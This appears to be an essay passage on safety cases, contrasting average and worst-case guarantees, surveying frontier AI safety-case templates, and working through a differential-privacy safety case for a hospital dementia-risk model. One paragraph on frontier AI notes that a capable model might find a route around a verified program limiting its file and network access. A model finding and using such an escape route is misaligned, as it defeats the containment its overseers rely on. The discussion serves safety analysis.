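An average is the right measure when failures are accidental and the decision depends on their total number, as when a company decides how many staff it needs to correct its classifier's mistakes. A worst-case guarantee would be harder to obtain and wouldn't estimate that total. But a patient who wants to know whether a model will reveal their diagnosis can't rely on an average over other patients, and a company can't rely on an average when attackers choose their targets. For both, even a loose worst-case limit is more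 relevant, as long as it rules out some of the harm they fear.

### What frontier AI safety cases use

No developer of frontier AI appears to have published a safety case that relies mainly on a parameterized guarantee. Lee and colleagues explain that strict deductive arguments are difficult for frontier systems because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and often have no agreed set of right answers to test it against. A company that builds on another firm's model may not know when that model changes, and a proof about the old version doesn't automatically apply to the new one.

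Most of the published work consists of templates and sketches. In one influential template, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute use tests of a model's capabilities to argue that it can't help much with cyberattacks. The institute has also sketched a safety case based on controlling a model that might be untrustworthy. Feakins and colleagues would instead identify hazards first, then show how decisions throughout development reduced the risk from each one.

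Formal evidence could still support part of such a case. Nobody can prove that a frontier model will behave well, but engineers may be able to verify a small program that limits which files and networks the model can reach. Littlewood and Rushby analysed this arrangement, in which a complex system runs beside a simple one that may be perfect. The shared-fault term would have to include any route around the program that the specification left out, and a capable model might be better than the engineers at finding one.

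### A full argument for a hospital model

Differential privacy for a small medical model is a more promising case, because a hospital can state the harm in advance and the theorem covers it directly. Suppose a hospital has records of 200,000 patients and wants to publish a model that estimates a person's risk of early dementia from 19 brain scan measurements. The model is a simple formula with 20 coefficients.

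The safety case claims that publishing version 1 of the model won't expose any of these patients to an unacceptable risk that someone will learn their diagnosis. Whether the model gives good medical advice is a separate question, which needs a clinical trial.

The hospital's ethics board, which includes patients, sets how much harm is tolerable. It decides that if someone is 10% sure a patient has dementia, that patient's records must not make them more than 20% sure.

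**Privacy parameters.** Under this limit, the earlier formula allows an ε of up to 0.81, and the hospital chooses 0.8. It sets δ to 10⁻⁸. Even a procedure that published each record with that probability would have only a one in 500 chance of exposing anyone.

**Privacy unit.** The guarantee covers everything the hospital holds on one patient, however many scans they have had.

Testers audit the training program by attacking it with access to every step, using their own list of patients. They also halve the noise in a copy of the program to check that they would detect the change. The model is small enough to train in seconds, so they can run the program hundreds of thousands of times.

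The hospital then considers the possibility that the guarantee doesn't hold. Suppose an insurer has a one in 1,000 chance of refusing cover to a patient over suspected dementia if the patient's records aren't used. If the guarantee holds, using the records can raise this to at most about 2.2 in 1,000. If there is also a 1% chance that the premises are false, and refusal is certain in that case, the limit rises to 12.2 in 1,000. Lowering ε to 0.4 would reduce the limit only to 11.5 in 1,000 and would roughly double the noise. Halving the chance that the premises are false would reduce it to 7.2 in 1,000, so the hospital should focus on checking the premises.

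The hospital can also prepare a fallback argument that doesn't depend on the noise. If it rounds each coefficient to 16 bits, the whole model contains 320 bits of information. An attacker who starts out 10% sure that a patient has dementia needs about 0.47 bits on average to settle the question. If the diagnoses are otherwise unrelated, even a completely broken privacy program could fully reveal no more than about 680 of the 200,000. This is only an average guarantee, so it can't rule out that any particular patient is among the 680, but it shows that one programming error couldn't expose everyone.

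The main defeaters are these:

| Reason for doubt | Hospital's response | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Some patients have two record numbers | Match records by name, birth date and address | For anyone missed, ε is 1.6 and a 10% suspicion can reach 36% |
| The program adds too little noise | Use an established library and audit it | Errors too small for the audit to detect |
| Insurers start with a stronger suspicion | Find out what data brokers sell | A 30% suspicion can reach 49% |
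| The model helps insurers judge anyone whose scan they have | Ask the ethics board to weigh this against the benefit of earlier diagnosis | The whole risk, because ε doesn't limit it |
| Noise makes the model miss cases | Compare it with doctors' current practice in a trial | Rare forms of dementia that the trial hardly covers |

The board has to accept each entry in the last column or refuse the release. If the model is too inaccurate at an ε of 0.8, the hospital can look for more patients or a simpler model, but to raise ε it would have to go back to the board and ask it to tolerate more harm.

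The safety case also says when the hospital will withdraw the model:

- a new audit or attack shows that the true ε is above 0.8
- the library's developers report an error in the version that the hospital used
- doctors find that the model misses more cases than it did in the trial

Withdrawing the model works well against the medical risk, because other hospitals can stop using it, but does little for privacy once strangers have a copy. Keeping the model on the hospital's own server wouldn't help much either. If the server returned exact risk scores, someone could work out all 20 coefficients from about 20 well-chosen queries. The hospital therefore has to resolve its doubts about privacy before anyone outside can use the model, though it can settle some of the medical questions in a limited trial.

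If the first privacy problem comes to light after publication, the hospital can only tell its patients and stop releasing anything else based on their records. Even without a problem, version 1 has used up the whole budget of 0.8, so the hospital can't retrain on the same patients without exceeding the board's limit. If it expects to need a second version, it should train the first with an ε of 0.4 and accept the extra noise.
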